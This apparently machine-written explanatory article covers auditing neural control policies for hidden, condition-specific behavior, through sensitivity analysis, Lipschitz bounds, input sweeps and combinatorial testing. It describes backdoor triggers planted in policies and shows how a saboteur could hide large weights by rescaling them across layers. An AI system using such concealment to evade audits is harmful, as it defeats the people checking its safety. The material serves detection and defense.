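# Auditing learned control policies for hidden, condition-specific behavior

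## What a hidden behavior in a control policy is

A learned control policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions for a car, an aircraft, a robot or another machine. Some policies are trained to imitate recorded human control. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the function's parameters to raise a numerical reward over many trial runs. Either kind can work well in almost all conditions but behave quite differently in a narrow set of them. This behavior is hidden in the sense that reading the parameters doesn't reveal it. Auditors try to find such conditions before they cause trouble in use.

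Control engineers call the machine and its surroundings the plant, and the function that controls it the policy or controller. At each time step, the policy receives an observation (a list of numbers such as speed and distance) and returns an action, such as a braking command. The action changes the plant, which produces the next observation. This cycle is called a closed loop. In its account of how researchers test such systems in simulation, the Stanford AI Lab adds disturbances to the loop, such as sensor noise, weather, and the behavior of other road users. An auditor has to consider the whole loop because the policy's own actions help determine which observations it will ever receive.

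### A small controller with a defect

As an example, an invented speed controller for a car takes four inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1: the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead, the closing speed (how fast that gap is shrinking) and the slope of the road. It outputs one command between -1, full braking, and 1, full acceleration. The command is sensible for nearly all inputs. But inside one box, 0.02 wide on every input, the controller outputs -1, while the inputs all around the box give 0.5, a moderate acceleration. The command falls from 0.5 to -1 across a ramp 0.001 wide on every side of the box. The box is a trigger region, a set of inputs in which a policy departs sharply from how it behaves nearby.

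The box fills 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 of the input space, or 1.6 parts in ten million. It is this small because four conditions must hold at once. Each condition alone is less narrow. If the speed scale runs up to 50 metres per second and the gap scale up to 100 metres, the box spans one metre per second of speed and two metres of gap.

How much harm the behavior does depends on the plant. Suppose full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. Within an eighth of a second, the car's speed has dropped out of the box and the controller commands acceleration again, so the passengers feel a jolt. A box with wider ranges for the inputs that braking changes would keep the brakes on longer.

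### How a network can contain such a box

Many policy networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit, or neuron, adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get u, then outputs σ(u) = max(0, u). For any observation x, some neurons are on (u > 0) and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network computes a single linear formula, action = Wx + b. When a change in x switches a neuron, W and b change. The input space is therefore divided into regions, with a linear function on each. These functions agree along the borders because a neuron's output is zero where it switches, so the action changes continuously with x.

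Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted the linear pieces that policies cross in four simulated locomotion tasks. The count grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, which ranged from 32 to 192. Training raised the density of pieces along the policy's usual path only moderately, by about 50 percent, and paths made of random actions ended up crossing pieces at a similar density. This suggests that, at least in these small networks, a policy could vary in about as much detail off its usual path as on it.

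The box needs very little of that room. Du and Wan (2022), in *Lecture 2*, of a University of Washington course on deep learning, give a recipe. Take one input z, an interval from a to b, and a ramp of width γ. Four ReLUs then make a plateau:

g(z) = σ((z − a + γ)/γ) − σ((z − a)/γ) − σ((z − b)/γ) + σ((z − b − γ)/γ)

This equals 1 between a and b, 0 beyond the ramps, and follows a straight line in between. One further ReLU combines the plateaus of the four inputs:

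G = σ(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ − 3)

G is 1 when all four inputs lie in their intervals and 0 when any one of them is past its ramp. The command 0.5 − 1.5G reproduces the defect and its immediate surroundings. This takes 17 neurons, four for each input plus one.

Telgarsky presents the same construction in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* and remarks that it has large weights. Here 1/γ is 1,000, and a weight of that size would stand out. But someone could easily hide it by multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, which doesn't change the function the network computes. If the steepness of the box is spread over the three layers of weights this way, no single weight needs to be above about 12.

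The usual measure of a function's steepness is its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Crossing one wall of the box changes the command by 1.5 over a distance of 0.001, a ratio of 1,500. At a corner, where all four inputs can be on their ramps at once, the ratio reaches 3,000. A ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can be arbitrarily large.

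True jumps can occur in policies that compute a score for each action on a short, fixed list, such as brake, coast and accelerate, and pick the action with the highest score. The scores vary continuously, but the chosen action changes abruptly when a different score becomes the highest. The example controller has a steep ramp and no true jump. The two look alike to an auditor who moves the inputs in steps of 0.01, but computing slopes distinguishes them, because the action of a policy that picks from a list has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump.

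A steep change in a policy's actions doesn't prove a defect. An emergency brake should come on sharply, and *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) makes the general point that one Lipschitz limit for the whole input space can rule out the best policy. A policy trained for smoothness can also still contain a hidden box. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalized the difference between a policy's actions at successive states, since jittery commands wear out robots. In one simulated walking task, their method cut a score of high-frequency jitter from 1.46 to 0.13 and increased the reward. But the penalty is an average over states that occur in training runs, so it doesn't account for a box that no run enters.

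### Where trigger regions come from

The simplest cause is a poor fit where training data were thin. If a million training examples were scattered evenly over the example controller's inputs, there would still be about a six-in-seven chance that none fell in the box. The command in such a gap comes from whichever linear pieces happen to extend into it. More data of the same sort may not help. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used collection of over a million robot episodes, made up of separately gathered sub-datasets, and found little variety within each and little overlap between them. Still, thin data alone would probably not produce a box with walls this steep. Earlier research reviewed by Cohan and colleagues found that trained ReLU networks tend towards smooth functions, so a broad, mildly wrong slope seems more likely.

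A policy can also learn a shortcut because the shortcut works in training. Xing and colleagues trained π0, a general-purpose robot policy, further on two batches of data. One always paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. In training, the viewpoint had predicted the right action as well as the words did, so the policy could ignore the words without losing accuracy. They also derived how strongly an irrelevant cue predicts the task when two sub-datasets share nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength is 4/(4 + V), where V is the total variety inside the sub-datasets, measured as entropy in bits. It is 1 when there is no variety, so the cue fully identifies the task, and it falls to a quarter at 12 bits.

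Reinforcement learning can produce shortcuts of this kind in the goal a policy pursues. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. When the cheese was rarely anywhere else during training, the mouse learned to go to the corner whether or not the cheese was there. The region where such a shortcut fails is a small part of the training data, but it may cover most of what the policy encounters after deployment.

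The remaining origin is deliberate planting, in which someone with access to the training process or the parameters installs a trigger region. This makes it a backdoor. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that fails when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves like a normal, well-trained policy. The trigger may be a pattern laid over the observation or something another agent does. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of an image, from sequential ones, such as a particular series of actions over four consecutive steps. An auditor who feeds in observations one at a time cannot set off a sequential trigger. The example box is an instant trigger, and a saboteur might write its 17 neurons in by hand.

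The origin of a hidden behavior affects where an auditor should look for it. Thin data leaves empty regions in the training set, and shortcuts can be traced to cues that always occur together there, but a saboteur can choose trigger conditions where the data show neither sign.

### Why average reward and test runs say little

If each run earns a reward between 0 and 1, a policy that fails completely in a fraction α of runs loses at most α from its average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a theorem on this for training that reliably gets within ε of the best possible average. If situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one make up a fraction α of training, and α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal throughout still counts as near-optimal.

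The theorem shows only that such a policy can exist. In their experiments, ordinary training produced such policies, and at far higher values of α than one might guess. In two of three maze tasks, the policies kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of training mazes were revealing ones; in the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent it. The misdirected policies scored well on the unrevealing mazes. For the example controller, if inputs were spread evenly and every moment in the box forfeited the full reward, the average reward would drop by 0.00000016, which is too little to see on a training curve. Policies with equal averages can therefore behave very differently. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proved that some near-optimal policies are hard to tell apart.

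The same arithmetic applies to test runs. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of proving self-driving cars safe to the combination of rare dangerous events and a space of driving situations with very many dimensions. The example has only four dimensions, yet a controller that issued ten commands a second, on inputs drawn uniformly at random, would land in the box only about once in 174 hours. Inputs in real driving are not random. Successive observations lie close together and the same roads recur, so a test fleet might never enter the box while one commuter crosses it on the same hill every morning. Robotaxi operators have recalled software over faults that ordinary driving had not exposed. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as an open question whether knowing how a policy was trained can predict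 its behavior in unfamiliar settings, and tests agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 such environments each.

### Three audit situations

The auditor must land in the box and also recognize that the command there is wrong. Software testers call this second step the test oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describes as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behavior for a given input. An oracle is any means of making that distinction. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) lists the cases the survey covers: specified oracles, oracles derived from other sources, implicit oracles such as a crash, and no automated oracle at all. For control policies, it is enough to ask what the auditor has available for judging a command.

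With a specification, the auditor knows precisely what the policy must or must not do over a stated set of inputs, such as "Never brake fully when the gap is above 0.5 and the closing speed is below 0.3." In their survey of safety validation, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification. If the box lies within the inputs that the rule covers, a single query inside it yields a counterexample, and nobody needs to interpret the result. However, somebody has to write the rule first, with some kind of failure in mind.

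An auditor who has only a reference controller, such as an older cruise control that engineers trust, can compare its commands with the new policy's on each input. If the older controller also gives about 0.5 in the box, the box shows up as a disagreement of 1.5. People train a new policy to behave differently from the old one, so this will be one of many disagreements, and the auditor must judge which ones matter. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026), which is about software in general, describes specifications and trusted reference implementations as precise where they apply but often missing in practice. It also warns against using a recording of the system's own past behavior instead, because a fault already present when the recording began passes as correct.

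In an undirected audit, the auditor has neither, and no description of the behavior to look for. Suppose a query happens to fall in the box and returns -1. This is full braking, a legitimate command that the controller rightly issues elsewhere. It is odd only in contrast with the outputs for inputs just outside the ramp, which the auditor sees only by querying there too. Even then, the sharp change might be legitimate emergency braking. This is the hard case, and evidence for any audit method has to show that the method can handle it.

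## Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a policy's output changes when its inputs change. It requires neither a specification nor a reference controller, so it is an obvious place to start an undirected audit. An auditor who doesn't know the box exists might still notice that the command changes unusually fast somewhere. Local methods measure the change around one observation at a time, while global methods combine measurements from the whole input space.

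### Gradients at sampled observations

For a policy with n inputs and m outputs, the local sensitivities at an observation x form an m × n table, the Jacobian J(x). Its entry in row i and column j is ∂aᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes with input j. The example controller has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row, the gradient. The spectral norm ‖J(x)‖₂ is the largest factor by which J(x) can stretch a small change in the inputs.

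An auditor who has the parameters can compute a row of the Jacobian by backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks. This costs about as much as two or three policy evaluations, however many inputs there are. Without the parameters, the auditor can nudge each input by a small step h and divide:

∂a/∂xⱼ ≈ (a(x + h·eⱼ) − a(x)) / h

Here eⱼ stands for a change in input j alone. This takes n + 1 evaluations, or five for the example.

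The gradient describes only the linear piece that contains the observation. On the ramp around the box the slope is 1,500, which an auditor would easily notice. But the ramp fills only about 7 parts in 100 million of the input space, less than half the volume of the box, so an audit that samples a million random observations has about a 7 percent chance of hitting it. Inside the box the command is flat at -1, so the gradient is zero, as it is just beyond the ramp. A gradient audit can therefore sample a point in the box without detecting anything unusual.

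Longer steps help by showing the auditor an output of -1 right next to one of 0.5. With h = 0.02, the width of the box, some nudges from outside land in the box and every nudge from inside leads out of it, so the test now detects the change from a volume five times that of the box. But it also uses five evaluations per observation, so it finds the box no more often per evaluation than random queries do.

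### Morris screening and Sobol indices

Engineers mostly use global methods to find out which inputs of an expensive simulation they can ignore. In Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, each input takes only a few evenly spaced values, often 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The auditor starts at a random point of this grid and changes one input at a time by a long step Δ, often 2/3, until every input has moved once. Each move gives an elementary effect:

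EEⱼ = (a(x + Δ·eⱼ) − a(x)) / Δ

After r such walks, the mean of |EEⱼ| measures how much input j matters, and the standard deviation of EEⱼ measures how much its effect varies across the input space. This takes r(n + 1) evaluations, so 50 walks on the example take 250.

That takes little computation, but the example's grid has only 4⁴ = 256 points. If none of them lies in the box, no walk will find it. If a point does, the change of 1.5 over a step of 2/3 appears as an effect of 2.25, which ordinary braking could also produce. Changing one input at a time is also a poor way to meet four conditions at once, because a move reaches the box only if the other three inputs are already in range.

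Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the output. For inputs drawn independently at random, they are

Sⱼ = Var(E[a | xⱼ]) / Var(a)

Tⱼ = E[Var(a | x₋ⱼ)] / Var(a)

where x₋ⱼ means all the inputs except xⱼ. The first-order index Sⱼ is the share of the variance that xⱼ explains by itself. The total index Tⱼ adds every interaction in which xⱼ takes part. A standard scheme estimates all the indices from N(n + 2) evaluations, which comes to 60,000 for the example if N is 10,000.

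In principle, the total index should suit the box, because the box's effect is almost pure interaction. If the controller gave 0.5 everywhere else, each input would have a first-order index of about 0.000008 and a total index of about 0.98. But a real controller's command also varies for good reasons. If its average is 0.5, the box adds 1.5² × 0.00000016, or about 0.00000036, to the variance. If the ordinary variance is, for example, 0.1, this changes a total index by less than 0.000004. The sampling error at N = 10,000 is about 0.01 and shrinks only with the square root of N, so N would have to be in the tens of billions to detect the box. By comparison, plain random queries would hit the box about once in six million.

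### Bounding the steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant L is the policy's steepest slope anywhere, so unlike an average slope, it isn't diluted when the box of inputs that triggers the hidden behavior is small. For a ReLU network, L is the largest value of ‖J(x)‖₂, the norm of the policy's Jacobian. Any slope an auditor measures is a lower bound on L. Upper bounds can be computed from the weights without evaluating the policy.

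The simplest upper bound multiplies the norms of the layers. A weight matrix W stretches a change by at most ‖W‖₂, and a ReLU never stretches it further, so

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂

for a network with K weight matrices. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the trivial bound, and Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, warn that it may substantially overestimate the true constant.

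A tighter bound uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, sets out the best-known version, LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer, take two inputs that differ by Δx. The weighted sums entering the neurons then differ by Δu = W₁Δx, and the neurons' outputs by some Δh. A ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so Δhᵢ(Δuᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron i. The solver looks for the smallest t, and a weight Tᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron, such that

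‖W₂Δh‖² − t‖Δx‖² + 2 Σᵢ TᵢΔhᵢ(Δuᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0

for every Δx and Δh. The sum is never negative in the real network, so the first two terms together can't be positive. The output therefore changes by at most √t times the change in input. The original version allowed a full matrix of weights in place of one per neuron, and researchers found counterexamples to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses the one-per-neuron form to avoid them.

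The 17-neuron network that reproduces the box has a true Lipschitz constant of 3,000. The semidefinite bound is 6,000 and the product of norms is 12,000. Both bounds ignore the neurons' biases, so they allow for combinations of on and off neurons that no input can produce. Shifting weight between layers, which hid the large weights earlier, leaves both bounds unchanged. Gradients sampled at a million random points would most likely all be zero.

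These lower and upper bounds are far enough apart that the box could exist without violating either. A high upper bound isn't evidence of a box either, because four ordinary layers with a norm of 10 each give a bound of 10,000. A low upper bound would be much more useful because it could rule the box out. If an auditor could establish that L is at most 10, the command would need a distance of at least 0.15 to fall by 1.5, so it couldn't drop to -1 and recover within a box 0.02 wide.

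Closing the gap takes a lot of computation. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes, and known exact methods take exponential time. LipSDP's matrix grows with the network's depth, but a faster variant called ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* bounds the slope within a chosen region of inputs, and its results approach the exact value as the region shrinks. Covering the input space with regions as small as the box would take 50⁴, or 6.25 million, of them, though bound propagation, a technique from formal verification, can avoid splitting the space so finely everywhere.

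### Steepness measured along real runs

For a robot with cameras or dozens of joints, most points in the input space are not observations that could ever occur. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, therefore measured steepness by running the plant. They chose 100 states where the demonstrators' actions were most ambiguous. From each one they added small random noise to the expert's action, 64 times over, and ran the simulator to get 64 slightly different next observations. They then asked the policy for an action at each. The estimate for a state is the largest value of

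‖change in the policy's action‖ / ‖noise added to the expert's action‖

and the final figure is the average over the 100 states.

Pan and colleagues compared regression policies, which output an action directly, with flow policies, which build one up in several steps from random noise. With position data as input, the regression and flow policies scored 0.90 and 0.45 on pushing a T-shaped block, 1.71 and 1.41 on hanging up a tool, and 14.07 and 12.43 on a series of kitchen tasks. The kitchen demonstrators had done their sub-tasks in varying orders. Pan and colleagues argue that when data are sparse and demonstrators choose differently in similar situations, both kinds of policy learn to switch steeply from one behavior to another. A healthy policy can therefore have many of these steep switches.

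The estimate is weak at detecting hidden boxes. It divides by the noise in the action rather than the change in the observation, so it mixes the plant's response with the policy's. Suppose the example controller issues ten commands a second and the noise is about 0.1. The noise then shifts the car's speed by only 0.08 metres per second, or 0.0016 on the input scale, so a test state would have to be very close to the edge of the box for the noise to push it across. Crossing the edge would give a score of 1.5/0.1 = 15 at that state, but averaging would reduce this to 0.15.

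### What smoothness training removes

Most work on limiting steepness aims to reduce jitter. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) traces jitter to simulators with idealized motors, which let a policy rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't follow. A common remedy is to penalize steepness in the training objective. *DAMP* (2026), on humanoid walking, penalizes the average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² over states and actions from the policy's own runs, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

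*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) penalized a humanoid's policy whenever the spectral norm of its Jacobian exceeded 2.0. In 1,024 simulated environments with random walking commands, this cut action jitter by about 15 percent and mean energy use by a third, although joint-velocity jitter rose slightly. A second version, with limits that differed by direction, cut action jitter by about a quarter. When a 2.5 kg weight jerked one of the physical robot's hands, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds with this version and in 2.4 seconds without any limit.

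An average penalty has a known weakness even at the states it covers. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, point out that it spends effort on states that are already smooth and fails to suppress the worst ones. They replaced the average with

T ln Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/T)

where ℓᵢ is the weighted penalty at state i and T is the average penalty in the batch, so states above the average count for more. With other changes to the penalty, this smoothed the policy in all six combinations of three tasks and two learning algorithms, and raised the reward in five. On a real four-legged robot, the policy stayed upright through sudden sideways commands that made the ordinary policy fall.

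Giving more weight to the worst states helps only if the batch contains them. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's method tests points within about one time step's movement of a recorded state. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* trains only on transitions that occurred. Like the penalty that Ahn and colleagues used, both methods can remove jitter but leave hidden behavior in a box of states that training runs never come near.

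A limit on sensitivity built into the weights holds at every input, visited or not. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, trained policies to imitate an expert while keeping the product of layer norms small. They then tested the policies with small errors in the observations, including errors from an adversary trained to change the policy's actions as much as possible.

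| Task | Limit on L | Reward without noise, ordinary / limited | Reward under adversarial noise, ordinary / limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 / 3,330 | 889 / 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 4,378 / 4,370 | 1,394 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 / 5,313 | 2,348 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 / 473 | 195 / 301 |

Results under attack varied a lot from run to run, but the average improved in every task. Performance without noise dropped only slightly, although Wu and colleagues also found that it suffers when the limit is too tight. The product is useful to an auditor because anyone with the weights can recompute it. If a saboteur wrote the 17 neurons into a policy with a declared limit of 50, the product would rise into the thousands. But a policy that truly meets a limit of 50 could still contain a trigger region, where the command falls by 1.5 and recovers within a width of 0.06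 on each input. That region would occupy about 13 millionths of the input space.

Tighter limits start to remove responses the machine needs. If L were at most 2 for the example controller, moving from 0.5 to full braking as the gap closed would take 0.75 of the gap scale, or 75 metres, if nothing else changed. He and Nakamura found that setting their limit much below 2.0 made the humanoid unstable. In a simulated task that rewards running speed, Kobayashi and Yamanaka's stronger smoothing reduced the reward. Moore and colleagues, who smoothed learned models of a robot's motion rather than policies, describe foot contact as a truly sharp event, and their smoothing gives up some physical accuracy there to make planning easier. A limit that varies across the input space could still allow emergency braking, but someone would first have to decide where sharp responses belong, which is already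 part of a specification.

### Jumps in outcome

A policy whose actions vary smoothly with its observations can still produce abrupt changes in outcome. Suppose a car must pass a point 40 metres ahead within 4 seconds, before a truck closes the gap. Its policy holds the speed constant whatever it observes, so the policy's Lipschitz constant is zero. At 10.01 metres per second the car gets through with 4 milliseconds to spare, but at 9.99 it arrives too late. The example box shows the opposite case, where the policy's command jumps by 1.5 but the car loses only about one metre per second before it accelerates again.

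Wu and colleagues prove a link between steepness and outcome, but only under assumptions that exclude cases like the truck. If observation errors are at most ε, they show that the worst loss of total reward is at most αLε, where

α = (L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

L_r and L_P limit how fast the reward and the plant's behavior change with state and action, R_max is the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The bound assumes that reward changes gradually, and a collision breaks that assumption. Even where the assumptions hold, the bound may be too loose to use. With γ = 0.99 and the other three constants equal to 1, α is 10,000. For a policy with L = 5 and errors of 0.03, the bound on lost reward is then 1,500, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100.

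A more practical approach is to measure the outcome directly, preferably as a margin. In the truck example, the margin is 4 − 40/v seconds at speed v, which changes smoothly even where the result flips from a pass to a crash. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) changed one input at a single time step in a strategy game about hacking a computer network. If the agent's action changed enough, they played the game to its end and counted the opponent's surviving machines. Eight of the ten most influential inputs described which of those machines defended which. Changing the most influential input in the first two steps tended to help the agent, while changing it later tended to hurt it. A sensitivity measured at one time step could therefore have the wrong sign for another, and checking every step requires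 simulating the rest of the game each time.

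## Sweeping the input space

A sweep runs the policy on a large set of inputs chosen in advance and examines every output. It can find a hidden box without measuring slopes, as long as one of the inputs falls inside it. Sweeps differ in how they choose inputs, and therefore in which regions they are sure to sample.

### Random sampling and the rule of three

Suppose an auditor draws inputs independently at random, and each has probability p of landing in the trigger region. One test misses the region with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability

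(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, the chance that all n random inputs miss must be no more than 0.05. That requires n to be at least about ln(20)/p, or 3/p, where p is the chance that a single random input hits. For the example box, p is 0.00000016, so the auditor needs about 19 million random inputs.

An auditor who doesn't know p can use the formula in reverse to bound it. If n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on p with 95 percent confidence is the value that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95 percent. This bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A million clean tests therefore bound the failure rate at about three in a million, which is still well above the rate the box would produce.

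The bound holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled, so a bound from uniformly sampled inputs doesn't apply to a commuter whose daily route crosses the box.

Even with the right distribution, showing that a policy is reliable enough can take an impractical number of tests. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, put the failure rate required of self-driving cars at around 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of driving by one car. Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then multiplying each result by the ratio of its real probability to its sampling probability. But this saves tests only if the tester already has some idea where the failures are.

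The formula also assumes that tests are independent and that each one could expose a failure. Successive observations on one drive are nearly identical, so an hour at ten commands a second doesn't amount to 36,000 independent tests. Li and colleagues describe a test in which two cars approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. An autopilot that ignores other traffic passes whenever the difference is larger. Failures can be redundant too. Li and colleagues cite a test generator whose 330 scenarios included 52 accidents, of which only four were distinct.

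In an undirected audit, the auditor also has to recognize a hit. About three of 19 million random inputs would fall in the box and return -1, but if the controller rightly brakes fully on 1 percent of inputs, another 190,000 would also return -1. The auditor could test eight more inputs around each of these, raising and lowering one input variable at a time by 0.03. Around a point in the box, all eight would return 0.5, whereas legitimate braking would usually continue in some direction. This adds only about 1.5 million tests, but it works because the auditor has decided to look for isolated pockets.

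### Grids and low-discrepancy sequences

A grid spaces its tests evenly. With 50 values per input (0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99), every interval 0.02 wide contains at least one value, so every box with sides of 0.02 contains at least one test. For the example, this takes 50⁴, or 6.25 million, tests, a third as many as random sampling needed. The grid is certain to hit the box, while the same number of random tests would miss it 37 percent of the time.

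The guarantee depends on a box width that the auditor has to guess. With four inputs, a box 0.01 wide would need 100 values per input and 100 million tests. Adding inputs is a greater problem. With ten inputs and a box 0.02 wide on each, the grid needs 50¹⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁷, which would take about 3,100 years at a million evaluations a second. Random sampling would need about three times as many tests. Using earlier results to choose each test can help. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched a grid of 12,016 candidate inputs for severe prediction errors. Within 64 tests, random search found such errors in 10.9 percent of runs, and their adaptive method found them in 54.7 percent.

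Grids can also miss some large regions. Suppose the controller misbehaves whenever the road slope is between 0.015 and 0.025, whatever the other inputs are. This region fills 1 percent of the input space, so 300 random tests would probably find it. All 6.25 million grid tests miss it because they use slopes of 0.01 and 0.03 but none in between.

Low-discrepancy sequences avoid repeating the same few values. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes, between the share of points in a box and the box's share of the volume. The Halton sequence keeps discrepancy low by computing the first input of test number n from n's binary digits, reversed and placed after the point, so tests 1, 2, 3 and 4 use 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. The other three inputs are computed the same way in bases 3, 5 and 7.

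The leading digits of each value depend only on the remainder when n is divided by a power of the base, so any 625 consecutive tests include one in every slab 0.01 wide, whichever input defines the slab. Guaranteeing a hit on the example box takes far more tests. Each side of the box contains a complete interval of width 1/128, 1/243, 1/125 or 1/343, depending on the base. These four denominators share no factors, so the right combination of remainders comes up once in every 128 × 243 × 125 × 343 tests, or about 1.3 billion. A hit would usually come much sooner, but if the auditor knows the width, the plain grid guarantees one in fewer tests.

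### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing keeps the grid's values but runs only some of their combinations. The tests form a t-way covering array, in which every combination of values of any t inputs appears at least once. For three on-off settings, a full grid has eight tests, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every combination of values of any two settings.

With 50 values for each of the example controller's four inputs, a three-way array takes 125,000 tests. One way to build it is to number each input's values from 0 to 49, take every combination of the first three inputs, and set the fourth to their sum modulo 50. Any three inputs then determine the remaining one, so every combination of values for any three inputs appears exactly once. But the box requires four conditions at once. The array contains one in 50 of the grid's points, so it has about a 2 percent chance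 of including the one point in the box. A two-way array takes 2,500 tests and has a 0.04 percent chance, and a four-way array is the full grid.

A sweep can use fewer tests than the full grid when a policy has more inputs than the trigger has conditions. Suppose the controller had ten inputs and the box depended on four of them. An auditor can give each input 53 values and create one test for every polynomial of degree three or less in arithmetic modulo 53, using the polynomial's values at ten fixed points as the ten inputs. Any four of these values determine the polynomial, so every combination of values for any four inputs appears exactly once in 53⁴, or about 7.9 million, tests. The full grid needs around 10¹⁷. Random sampling also benefits, since 19 million tests still give a 95 percent chance of hitting the box when the other six inputs don't matter.

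This method has a good record with conventional software. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2016 that one or two parameters cause most failures and that no known failure had involved more than six. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that testing combinations of two to four parameters can find more than 90 percent of software failures. The method probably works because each branch of a conventional program tests only a few variables, and the program treats all values on the same side of a branch alike.

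Combinatorial testing may work less well on control software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), which tested train-control programs, found signs that faults can involve more parameters than earlier research suggested. It concluded that even testing all four-way combinations of parameter values might not give reasonable assurance, because behavior also depended on timing and on which continuous values the tester chose.

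The method carries over to a network only if the trigger involves at most t inputs. *TestifAI* (2026) states this as an assumption of combinatorial testing, but a network's structure doesn't enforce it, because a neuron can combine every input in one weighted sum. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first reduce continuous inputs to a finite set of values. Each value must then represent a whole interval. If the intervals are wider than the trigger region, the array can include the right combination of intervals and still miss the region.

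Some learned shortcuts meet these conditions. The robot policy that followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction failed on a combination of two factors. A two-way array of viewpoints and instructions would have included that combination, but only if the tester had listed viewpoint as a factor. A saboteur can make a trigger depend on more factors. A trigger patch of 3 × 3 pixels involves nine inputs if each pixel counts as one.

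There is little direct evidence of how many conditions a typical network failure involves. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) applied two-way testing to neurons within a layer and concluded that the experience with software might carry over. It left the effect of larger t to future work, so it doesn't establish that number.

### Filling in between the tests

Any sweep leaves gaps, so the auditor needs a reason to think that the policy behaves in a gap as it does at the surrounding tests. One such reason is a bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply its output can change. With ten evenly spaced values per input, every point in the example's input space is within 0.1 of a test. If the controller's Lipschitz constant were at most 10, its command at any point could differ from the command at the nearest test by at most 1, so 10,000 tests would rule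 out an undetected fall of 1.5. The true constant is 3,000, so ruling out the same fall this way would take more than 2,000 values per input, or more than 16 trillion tests.

Testers of self-driving cars often assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues checked this assumption on eight open autopilots. Four are modular, with separate components for tasks such as planning (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL), and four are end-to-end AI systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

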